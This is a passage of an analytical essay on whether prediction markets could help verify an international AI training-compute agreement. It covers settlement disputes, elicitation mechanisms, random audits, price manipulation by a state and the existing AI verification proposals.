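Traders can also agree on the facts and still disagree about how a contract should settle. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced a memorandum to end their war, and Polymarket had a contract on whether they would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The rules required a lasting end to hostilities, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The memorandum promised an immediate and permanent end to military operations but gave both sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, according to Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*.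 Although traders disputed whether that was permanent and whether an announcement was enough without a public signing, the contract settled as "yes".

An AI agreement could easily contain a phrase as ambiguous as "permanent". Suppose it forbids any "significant training run" without notice, and State X gives the panel all its records. They show that a laboratory used 7 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model on text, and three months later used another 5 × 10²⁵ to train the same model on programming tasks. If most experts consider anything above 10²⁶ operations significant, the panel must decide whether this was one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, which would break the agreement, or two smaller runs, which wouldn't. It might also have to decide whether to count failed attempts, or the computation another model used to write the training data. More evidence wouldn't settle these questions, because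 they are about what the agreement's words mean.

The treaty could instead limit the total computation spent on one model, and on any model derived from it, to 10²⁶ operations in any 12 months. That would settle the example, although the laboratory could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and traders could still argue about what "derived" means. Diplomats sometimes choose vague words because they can't agree on precise ones. The writer of Contract B could supply her own definition, but the price would then reflect compliance with that definition, not the treaty.

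### Judges who can bet

Polymarket's international exchange leaves disputed settlements to a vote. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, about $750 in the Strategy case. Anyone can challenge it by putting down the same amount. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome, and people with more tokens have more votes.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no independent check on the vote. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the wrong one cost almost nothing, so a large token holder could buy them, vote for the wrong outcome and collect a dollar on each. The paper's example is a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market settled as "yes" even though the two countries had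 reached no such agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great attributes this to one holder who cast a large number of votes (*Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

A Wall Street Journal investigation of the voters in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes, according to a summary in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract. Few courts would let a judge with such a stake decide a case, though this doesn't prove that those voters changed the result.

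Liu and colleagues propose that voters put down deposits at least as large as what they could gain by cheating. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the deposits of voters who had backed a false outcome. Voters would also receive a fee for checking the outcome. In simulations based on Polymarket's records, fees of $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets the system accepted, under ordinary assumptions about costs.

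A fee of $120 might pay someone to read the news and a contract's rules, but not to inspect a data centre. Deposits deter only people who want to make money, and State X might forfeit a few million dollars to avoid an official finding that it had cheated. The proposal also depends on a reviewer who can establish the truth. If the sponsor had one for Contract B, it could use that reviewer as the panel.

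### Tampering with the source

Someone who wants to rig a settlement can also tamper with the evidence. In November 2025 traders had put $1.3 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The contract relied on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Just before settlement, somebody edited the map to show that Russia had taken a key intersection. Some bettors stood to make as much as 330 times their stake, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Polymarket paid them, and by the next morning the Russian advance was gone from the map.

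The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised but did not mention betting. The institute then removed a researcher's name from its website, and Responsible Statecraft's source said the institute had fired him. There seems to be no public proof that whoever made the edit had bet on the town. The institute had never agreed to judge these bets, and told reporters that it strongly objected to the use of its maps to settle them.

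Four months later, bettors tried to make a journalist change a report. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, wrote that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count under the rules. So anyone who had bet on "no" needed Fabian to write that interception debris had fallen there instead.

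*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers first asked Fabian politely for a correction, and one of them forged a reply in which he appeared to agree. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. A man calling himself Haim then sent threats that mentioned Fabian's parents and neighbourhood, and wrote that the report would cost his group $900,000. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages, according to its article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian went to the police and did not change his report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

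Anyone who wanted to bribe or frighten the panel behind Contract B would presumably know its members' names. The sponsor could forbid the members to trade, keep their individual votes secret and make them publish their reasons. It could also limit how much people can bet, although this would weaken an insider's reason to trade. These measures would help little against State X, which has far more at stake than a bet.

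### Betting on what anyone can measure

The sponsor could avoid the panel by opening contracts on public signs of a secret training run. One might pay if satellite analysts estimate by June that State X's supposed weather centre draws more than 200 megawatts. Others might cover chip purchases, or whether a laboratory later releases a model that seems too good for its declared computing capacity. Such contracts settle quickly, and after a few dozen the sponsor would know roughly how far to trust the prices.

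But a measurable event can have an innocent cause. Suppose 80% of sites with a secret run would exceed 200 megawatts, as would 40% of lawful sites, which use the power to serve customers. If the chance of a secret run is 10%, the contract should open at 44 cents. With the market maker's *b* still at $100,000, an insider who knows about the run would push the price to 80 cents and expect to make about $27,200. That is about six times what she could expect from Contract B if the panel had a 20% chance of finding the run.

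However, the sponsor would learn much less. Even if the analysts confirm that the site draws more than 200 megawatts, the probability of a secret run rises only from 10% to about 18%. An employee who knew that the weather centre had signed up a big commercial customer would also push the price up. State X could spread the run over several sites, buy chips through middlemen, and never release the model. These contracts therefore seem useful for estimating a rival's training capacity, but poor at showing which models it has trained.

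### Waiting for the archives

Some secrets come out eventually. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had kept developing biological weapons in breach of a convention in force since 1975. A contract with a distant deadline could pay out when a government opens its records, and the sponsor could follow the price until then.

Tying up money for so long distorts that price. At 4% interest, a dollar payable in 25 years is worth about 38 cents today, so a sensible trader wouldn't pay more than 38 cents even for a contract certain to pay out. An insider who staked $219,700 for 25 years would give up about $366,000 in interest to gain $219,700.

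The sponsor could solve this by putting the stakes in government bonds and passing on the interest, but it can't do much about the wait. A 35-year-old engineer would risk prison now and collect at 60. The archives also might not settle the question. Governments often exempt intelligence sources from release, State X may never open its records, and the sponsor's own files would show only what the sponsor had found out.

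A more practical version would offer the same contract with several deadlines, say one, three and ten years away. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied 338 such sets on Polymarket. A week before the American strike on Iran in February 2026, a contract on a strike by the end of that month cost 20 cents, while one with a deadline of 31 December cost 75. Traders thought a strike was likely but did not expect it so soon. Across the markets studied, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. An insider in State X would probably also know more about whether her laboratory has cheated than about when the panel will notice, so a longer deadline would suit her better, though it wouldn't help if the panel never noticed.

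### Paying people without learning the truth

Economists and computer scientists have tried to reward people for their answers without checking those answers against the truth. In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, the organiser pays each person according to how well her answer predicts somebody else's.

The sponsor asks several of State X's engineers whether they have seen anything odd. The chance of a secret run is 20%. If there is one, each engineer has an 80% chance of seeing something odd, and if there isn't, the chance is 20%. An engineer who has seen something odd should expect a 50% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will say "yes", and an engineer who hasn't should expect a chance of about 24%. The organiser therefore treats "yes" as a forecast of 50% and "no" as a forecast of 24%, and gives the engineer a Brier score based on the colleague's answer.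 Lower scores earn more money.

| What the engineer saw | Expected score if honest | Expected score if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| Something odd | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Nothing odd | 0.18 | 0.25 |

If her colleague is honest, she does best by being honest too, and nobody has to find out whether the run took place. But if all the engineers agree to say "no", each scores 0.06, while honest engineers average 0.20, so they earn more by lying together. State X could order them to say "no", and the sponsor would pay them for obeying.

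The method also fails when most respondents know nothing. Suppose the engineer's answer is compared with that of a hobbyist who has only read the newspapers. Her secret doesn't help her guess what he will say, so she has no reason to reveal it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in such cases a person does at least as well by giving the same answer whatever she knows.

The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This second reward is

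ln(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. In the example, if there is a secret run and many engineers respond, 80% say "yes", while the average prediction is 43%. Saying "yes" earns ln(0.80/0.43), or 0.62, and saying "no" costs about 1.0. If there is no secret run, "yes" loses points and "no" gains some. An engineer doesn't know which case she is in, but she can expect to do better by reporting what she saw.

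The serum doesn't stop collusion either. When the two rewards have equal weight, everybody's scores add up to zero, so a group that lies together loses nothing on average. Uninformed respondents can also make informed ones lose points for telling the truth. Suppose 12 insiders say "yes" and 1,000 hobbyists say "no", and the hobbyists expected 5% to say "yes". Only 1.2% do, so the insiders lose points. Asking only the insiders is also a problem, because Prelec's result assumes a large group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a proof by Witkowski and Parkes that the serum can fail to reward honesty in a group of three.

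*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design closer to a market. People state a probability one after another, and after each forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market ends. The last forecast is then used in place of the true answer. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the probability towards it, and the last few receive a flat fee. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so if everyone is rational and honest, her forecast should be a good substitute for the facts.

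The proof requires a large supply of informed people who hold independent evidence and start from the same beliefs. A secret training run has no such supply. Suppose an insider raises the probability from 10% to 90%, with the same $100,000 scale for payments. If later forecasters believe her and the market ends at 90%, she gains about $175,800. If they don't believe her and it ends at 15%, she loses about $153,800. Her payment depends on whether other forecasters trust an anonymous forecast, and State X could supply many of those forecasters.

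There is little evidence from practice on how well self-resolving markets work. One group of researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments, and settled it at the final prices because the experiments took too long. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the market to be settled by the results of the experiments.

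### Random audits

If inspectors can establish the truth at some sites, the sponsor can open a contract for each site and settle a random sample of them. Suppose State X has declared 50 data centres, and each has its own contract on whether inspectors would find a forbidden training run there. The inspectors visit ten sites chosen at random. The exchange settles those ten contracts, cancels the other 40 and refunds the money traders put into the cancelled ones.

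Because of the refund, the insider loses nothing if her site isn't drawn, so she can ignore that possibility when she chooses a price. If she is 90% sure that inspectors would find the run, she pushes the price to 90%. Her expected profit is a fifth of $175,800, or about $35,200. Under Contract B, with a similar chance of discovery, she would earn about $4,400 and move the price only to 20%. With the usual market maker on every contract, the sponsor could lose at most about $2.3 million on the ten that count.

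The sites to inspect have to be drawn at random. If the inspectors chose sites that already looked suspicious, traders would price the chance of finding a violation at a suspicious site, and the prices would overstate the chance of a violation at ordinary sites.

Adding peer prediction to the audits probably wouldn't help. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares spot checks alone with spot checks combined with peer prediction. Under fairly natural conditions, and for every peer-prediction method its authors knew of, the combined scheme needed at least as many checks as spot-checking alone to make honesty the best strategy.

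Random audits come closest to solving the settlement problem, but only for sites that inspectors can enter. State X would have to let them in before it had time to erase the records, and the random selection would leave out any data centre it had not declared.

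## Manipulation of prices and deliberate deception

State X can mislead the sponsor by trading, without interfering with the panel or the evidence. It could sell Contract B to make a real violation look unlikely, or buy it to raise a false alarm. Stiglitz warned of both dangers in 2003. Hanson has long replied that attempts at such manipulation should make prices more accurate on average.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

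A manipulator moves the price away from what he believes, so he expects to lose money, and somebody else can win it. Suppose the true chance of a finding is 10% and he pushes the price to 50%, in a market with Hanson's market maker and *b* at $100,000. A trader who knows that 10% is right can push the price back and expect to make about $36,800, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. If this happens often, more people will find it profitable to study State X.

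Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Their manipulator wants the price to be near some target, which the other traders know only roughly. Suppose traders expect State X to sell about $50,000 of contracts in order to look innocent. If sales total $50,000, the price stays where it was. If they total $80,000, traders suspect that some of the sellers know something, and the price falls. If they total only $20,000, it rises. State X can surprise the market on a given day, but it can't bias the price on average. Its unpredictability also gives informed traders more to gain, so more people become informed and average accuracy can improve.

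*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that a manipulator's buying raises the price only if everyone else's trades stay the same. They don't, according to the post, because the chance to profit from the manipulator draws in other traders.

The result depends on favorable assumptions. An earlier paper on the model, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. This is unrealistic for an engineer who risks her savings and imprisonment. The other traders also need enough money to outbid the manipulator and a fair idea of how likely manipulation is. Most importantly, they must expect the contract to pay out according to the truth.

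### Laboratory experiments that disagree

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. Students traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The researchers told half the students one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the rest the second, so between them the students had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some markets, the researchers also paid certain traders a bonus for a higher median price. The other traders knew that these traders wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

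In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked observers who saw only the market to predict whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who predicted the value they wanted. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers' predictions were no less accurate.

Porter then helped run an experiment that had the opposite result. Deck and colleagues gave each of eight traders 300 units of cash and a private hint that was right two times out of three. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the true answer. The researchers paid him only according to how much outside forecasters invested in the wrong outcome, regardless of his trading profits or losses.

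Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all the hints combined, or 0.59 when the traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Inexperienced forecasters who watched these prices tended to invest in the wrong outcome, so they would have done better by ignoring the market. The manipulators had no reason to seek a trading profit, but they made one in almost 70% of the periods they took part in.

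The researchers ran only one session of each kind, so an unusual group of students could have affected the result, and they deliberately made the manipulator's job easy. But State X would have the same advantages. It would know whether it was cheating, have far more money than the other traders, and care much more about the sponsor's beliefs than about a trading loss. In the earlier experiments, the manipulators bore their own losses, and each could leave the expensive trades to the others.

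### How long false prices last

Tests in real markets have also had mixed results. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Apparently some bettors thought a large bet showed inside knowledge and others didn't, and their reactions roughly offset each other.

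*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines attacks on election markets. On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales on TradeSports cut the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within minutes of the last sale, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. A smaller attack in September took about 45 minutes to wear off. Party officials openly took part in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, and prices there generally returned to near their earlier level within days of an alleged manipulation.

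During the 2000 presidential campaign, one author also manipulated the Iowa Electronic Markets himself, making 11 planned sets of trades worth $3,116 in total, or about 2% of all trading. He used the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose at random which candidate to back. Prices typically returned to their starting level within a few hours.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found effects that lasted much longer in a larger experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They randomly assigned 817 markets on the website Manifold to a bet that raised the price by five points, one that lowered it by five points, or no bet. They excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Traders on Manifold used a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was still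 about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Traders can also manipulate prices when real money is at stake. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the original experiment, but the effect was still visible when the follow-up ended six days later.

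One reason these prices recovered so slowly, when Bush's recovered in minutes, is that traders partly learn from the price. A five-point change looks plausible, but a 44-point fall in three minutes looks like a mistake or a trick. The Manifold markets were also small, with 27 traders on average, and most would not settle for months. In Camerer's racetrack experiment, by contrast, bettors learned the result almost at once, and he withdrew his bets. Rhode and Strumpf's experiment also had too few trades to detect small, lasting effects reliably.

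The differences between the Manifold markets support this explanation. After a week, markets with an above-average number of traders had recovered by 33%, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find an independent forecast, had recovered by 47%, compared with 23% for those whose question did not. The Metaculus difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

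By these standards, Contract B would be easy to manipulate because it would have few informed traders, no good independent forecast and no early result. State X could also move the price by a few points every week, which Rasooly and Rozzi think would work better than the single bets they made.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one very rich bettor has a mistaken or dishonest view and ordinary bettors start with between $100 and $1,000 each. Doubling either the rich bettor's share of the market's money or the size of the error roughly doubles the shift in price. The distortion lasts longer if the other bettors learn slowly or follow the price. It eventually fades, but the simulated bettors receive new, somewhat imprecise information about public opinion at every step. The public gets no regular updates on a secret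 training run, so a false price for Contract B could last much longer.

### What it would cost State X to suppress the signal

Suppose an insider trying to expose State X has staked $219,700 of her savings and raised Contract B from 10% to 90%. State X can bet against a finding until the price is back at 10%. Because the price ends where it began, the market maker breaks even whatever the panel finds, and State X has in effect taken the other side of the insider's bet. If the panel later finds the violation, State X loses about $219,700. If State X hides the evidence well enough to prevent a finding, it gains the insider's stake.

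State X doesn't have to go all the way to 10%. The table shows its options, if nobody trades after it.

| State X lowers the price from 90% to | Its loss if the panel finds the violation | Its gain if the panel doesn't | It expects a profit if the chance of a finding is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $58,800 | $160,900 | 73% |
| 30% | $109,900 | $194,600 | 64% |
| 10% | $219,700 | $219,700 | 50% |
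| 1% | $450,000 | $229,300 | 34% |

If State X thinks the panel has a 20% chance of finding the violation, it can push the price from 90% to 10% and expect to make about $131,800. Most of that price move isn't manipulation, because a trader who honestly believed the chance was 20% would also sell until the price reached 20%. Only the last 10 points go beyond that belief. State X also knows better than anyone how carefully it has hidden the evidence, so it may be the best-informed trader in the market, whereas Hanson's argument treats the manipulator as a poorly informed trader who loses money to others.

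Other traders could push the price back up, but each would need a lot of money and a good reason to think the panel will succeed. An insider who has already spent her savings could not buy more. If somebody did raise the price to 90% again, State X could push it back down. Ten rounds would cost State X at most $2.2 million, or about 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

The sponsor could make suppression more expensive by raising *b* to $10 million, which would put about $22 million of State X's money at risk in each round. But an engineer with $10,000 could then lift the price only from 10% to about 10.1%.

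Hanson's theory works if settlement is reliable. If the panel would find the violation 90% of the time, State X should expect to lose about $175,800 to the insider by pushing the price down to 10%. State X might still accept that loss for three more months of secrecy, but word of such profits might attract others.

### False stories and planted insiders

State X can also deceive the market without trading. It could tell 200 employees that the laboratory had cancelled its large training run, while a dozen others continued it in another building. Any of the 200 who traded would bet against a violation. Checking their identities and jobs would only make the sponsor more confident, because they would be genuine employees reporting what they believed. This deception would cost State X almost nothing, and Hanson's theory offers little protection against it, because the theory concerns manipulators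 who trade for reasons other than profit, and these employees would be trading for profit.

Planting an insider takes more work. State X's security service could let a real engineer win bets on Contract A, where the secrets are minor, and the sponsor's subsidy would fund part of her winnings. Once these wins had taught other traders to follow her account, she could bet heavily against a violation on Contract B. British intelligence used captured German agents in much the same way during the Second World War, sending Berlin true but harmless reports so that it would believe the false ones.

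*Informed Manipulation* models a milder version in share trading, in which an insider sometimes trades against her own information at a short-term loss because misleading other traders helps her profit from it later. This can make sense when other traders are unsure whether there is an insider, as they would be with Contract B. An observer therefore can't assume that a genuine insider always bets on what she knows, even when her only aim is profit.

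State X might also benefit from raising false alarms. If it is obeying the agreement, it can push Contract B from 10% to 50% at a loss of about $58,800, and perhaps provoke an inspection that finds nothing. If the agreement allowed seven inspections a year, the number the Americans wanted in 1963, State X could try to waste all seven for about $411,000. After several embarrassing inspections, the sponsor might ignore the next price rise, even if it reflected a real violation.

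Markets resist false alarms better than they resist suppression, because a contract on a violation that didn't happen will normally pay nothing. A trader who doubts a rumour can bet against it and collect at the deadline. The sponsor could also refuse to order an inspection based on a price alone, though that would make the market less useful.

State X might use Contract A to exaggerate its progress in AI, hoping to attract investors, impress allies or persuade a rival that export controls had already failed. Raising the price of a release from 40% to 80% would cost it about $109,900 if the model didn't appear. The rival might instead tighten the controls or speed up its own programme, and everyone would learn at the deadline that the model hadn't been released.

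Feigned weakness is easier to keep up than feigned strength. If State X wanted its rival to relax, it could bet against a release and keep its best model private. It would then win its bets, and outsiders would have no way of knowing the model existed. The same deception could help it get easier terms in negotiations, since other states may see less need to limit a state that seems to be behind.

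### The price as a leak detector

A security service could look for leaks by giving different people different stories and seeing which one affected the price. This would be more active than waiting for the price to jump and then searching for a trader among the dozen people who know about a secret run.

Suppose the service is sure that one of twelve people is trading. It tells six of them that inspectors have discovered the run, and tells the other six nothing. If the trader is among the first six, there might be a 50% chance that she buys enough to make the price jump visibly that week. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the price jumps for unrelated reasons. If it does jump, the probability that she is among the first six rises from 50% to about 91%. The service can then divide those six again. Three or four successful tests would probably leave one name, although it might be the wrong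 one if a hobbyist's trade happened to move the price during a test.

A public ledger would also help, because the service could compare the exact minute of each bet with shift schedules, door records and internet traffic. It wouldn't need to break the market's encryption or get the trader's name from the exchange.

State X could also test how well it was fooling the sponsor by moving some equipment in plain view of satellites and watching whether the price of Contract B rose. If it didn't, either nobody had noticed or nobody who had noticed was trading. The test is unreliable, but State X could run it cheaply and as often as it liked. Hegseth's warning about American troops is based on the same idea.

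### Foreign influence: cases and warnings

A government might also move a price to influence the public rather than another government's analysts, and the publicity could be cheap. Rhode and Strumpf note that the TradeSports attack in October 2004 involved only $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal, one of the papers that covered it, would have cost $200,000. The price recovered almost immediately, but by then the move had become news. Some people suspected the financier George Soros, though the evidence showed only that a single investor was responsible, not his motive or nationality.

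Before the 2024 presidential election, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds, according to Smart and colleagues. This shows that one foreign trader could move a prominent political price. The bet isn't proof of an influence operation, because the trader may have made it expecting to win, and Trump did win.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) looked for a more general link between trading and the news. It identified 44,976 occasions in 2024 and 2025 when heavy one-sided trading accompanied a price change of at least five points. Over the following days, news articles cited that market's odds about 33% more often than usual. But the same event could have attracted both traders and journalists, so this doesn't show that the trades caused the coverage.

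Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much money somebody would have to trade to move a price by five points and get the result into the news. They put it at about $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and famous markets, because obscure markets are cheaper to move but journalists seldom cite them. A manipulator might lose much less than the amount traded, or even make a profit, and a government could easily afford to trade that much. However, Ibrahim and Zaki didn't identify the traders or try to establish their motives, so their estimate isn't evidence that an attack took place.

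After studying two years of trades on the exchange Intrade before the 2012 election, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) warn in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that rich partisans could manipulate political markets. Smart and colleagues worry that false odds could affect how people vote, but acknowledge that researchers haven't settled whether they do. There is good evidence that wealthy traders can move prices and that prices reach the news, but much weaker evidence that these prices change anyone's vote. None of these studies found a foreign government manipulating prices.

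### Defences and what they cost

Identity checks on traders would stop one official from pretending to be a hundred people, but a state could still recruit a hundred real people, and it can issue passports to anyone it likes. The checks would also scare off insiders, such as an engineer informing on the state, so they hinder insiders more than the state.

Limits on stakes have a similar weakness. Smart and colleagues favour limits on trades or budgets where regulators can enforce them, and these would restrain a lone rich gambler. But with a limit of $2,000 per person, State X would need only 110 people to stake the $219,700 in the earlier example. A ministry can find that many among its employees, while an engineer can't safely recruit that many accomplices.

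Hiding the price would protect better against leak hunting and propaganda. Traders could send sealed orders, such as "spend up to $10,000 at no more than 60 cents a contract", and learn the result only at settlement. Only the sponsor would see the price. State X could still submit orders to distort it, but wouldn't know how well they had worked or whether an insider had traded the other way.

Secrecy would also remove the correction that Hanson relies on. Traders who can't see the price can't tell when it is false, so they can't compete to profit by correcting it. The engineer would have to trust the sponsor to record her order honestly, protect its records from State X's hackers and pay her years later. Publishing prices after a month's delay would be a compromise that helps traders a little and still makes it harder for a security service to match a price jump with a particular meeting.

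Several parallel markets would force State X to pay for each one it wanted to manipulate, and would help the sponsor notice an attack. In the Iowa experiment, two contracts depended on the same vote, and when the researcher traded in only one, the other's price hardly moved. A sponsor could run Contract B beside contracts on chip purchases and electricity use. If a large sale cut Contract B's price from 90% to 10% while the other prices stayed high, the sponsor would have reason to suspect manipulation.

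But the contracts must be closely related for this to work, and an insider with $10,000 can't support the price in all of them, while State X can afford to manipulate them all. If the sponsor ran four copies of Contract B, each with the usual market maker, State X would risk about $879,000 to push them all from 90% to 10%, while the sponsor's greatest possible loss would rise to about $921,000.

On an ordinary exchange, the sponsor could also look for signs of manipulation in traders' offers and the volume of trading. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The balance between other traders' offers to buy and to sell therefore remained informative, and the forecasters who earned most relied on it. Trading was also heavier when a manipulator was active, with about 26 trades per period compared with 16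 otherwise. However, genuine news also increases trading, and a manipulator who knew what the sponsor was watching could place misleading offers. Hanson's market maker quotes its own price, so the sponsor would have no such offers to study.

Too much suspicion can also be a problem. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers used market prices to choose policies. When the managers suspected manipulation, they made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. State X could exploit this at no cost by hinting that it trades.

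## What a price movement would tell a treaty monitor

Suppose Contract B has traded at about 5 cents for a year, and one afternoon it jumps to 35. An official who monitors the agreement should treat the jump as a piece of evidence, and ask how often such jumps happen when State X is cheating and how often they happen when it isn't. The official shouldn't read the new price as a 35% chance that State X is cheating, because Contract B would have few informed traders and no track record, and one person's trade could have set the price.

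### Updating on a jump

The figures in this example are illustrative. Before the jump, the official thinks there is a 5% chance of a violation this year. If there is one, there is a 20% chance that an insider's trade makes the price jump. If State X complies, there is a 5% chance of a jump from noise or manipulation.

Imagine 2,000 such years. State X cheats in 100 of them, and the price jumps in 20 of those. It is honest in 1,900, and the price jumps in 95 of those. That makes 115 jumps, of which 20 accompany a real violation, so a jump raises the probability from 5% to about 17%. In the other 1,885 years the price stays quiet, and State X is cheating in 80 of them, or about 4%. (Noise could also cause a jump while State X is cheating. Allowing for that raises the 17% to about 20%.)

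A year without a price jump is weak evidence of compliance because four out of five violations produce no jump. Ten such years would bring the probability of a long-running violation below 1% if each year gave insiders an independent chance to trade. But an engineer who is too frightened to trade in the first year is probably still too frightened in the tenth, so ten years without a jump may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

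A jump deserves a closer look, since 17% is more than three times the starting figure. But an official who publicly accused State X after every jump would be wrong about five times in six.

The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds:

odds after the jump = odds before × (chance of a jump if State X is cheating / chance of a jump if it is honest).

Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the ratio is 20/5, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 19. The table shows how the result changes if false jumps are rarer or more common.

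| Chance of a jump in an honest year | Probability of a violation after a jump | After no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, a price jump gives the monitor no evidence of a violation. State X could cause this by buying enough contracts to move the price in about one out of every six years in which it complies with the treaty.

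Insiders may also be much less willing to trade than the example assumes. If they move the price in only 2% of violations, noise causes most of the jumps even when State X is cheating, and a jump raises the probability of a violation from 5% to only about 7%.

The sponsor could estimate the rate of false jumps by opening the same contract on a few countries that certainly have no secret programme, though these contracts would probably attract fewer rumours and manipulators. The sponsor has no similar way to estimate how often insiders trade, because that would require a long list of proven violations.

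A jump is more useful alongside other evidence. In the earlier example of the supposed weather centre, high power use was twice as likely at a site with a secret run as at a lawful one. If the official sees both a jump and high power use, the odds become 8 to 19, or about 30%. But this assumes the two signs are independent. If the jump happened because a hobbyist read the published power estimate and bought contracts, it adds nothing and the probability is only about 10%.

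### What the published verification plans rely on

Researchers have published long, detailed plans for verifying AI agreements, but markets and forecasting seem to play no part in them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals, and its tables include no prediction markets or forecasting tournaments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines six main methods and 15 supplementary ones, and none of them is a market or a tournament. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has no heading on the subject in its detailed table of contents. There is no sign that any of these researchers considered markets and rejected them.

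Most of the plans start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could then check whether the chips' activity at a declared data centre matches what was declared. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chips' power use with sensors and having inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers they trust. If the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or take suspiciously long to do it, they may also be doing undeclared work.

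Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. But if it worked, inspectors would learn far more about a declared site from it than from a price, and they could repeat the measurement if State X disputed it.

Unlike these methods, a market doesn't need State X's cooperation. Satellites and spies don't either, but Harack and colleagues think such unilateral methods are of limited use for checking computations. An engineer who works on the machines knows what they are computing, so a market could in principle reveal something that a satellite can't.

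### Sites that only the staff know about

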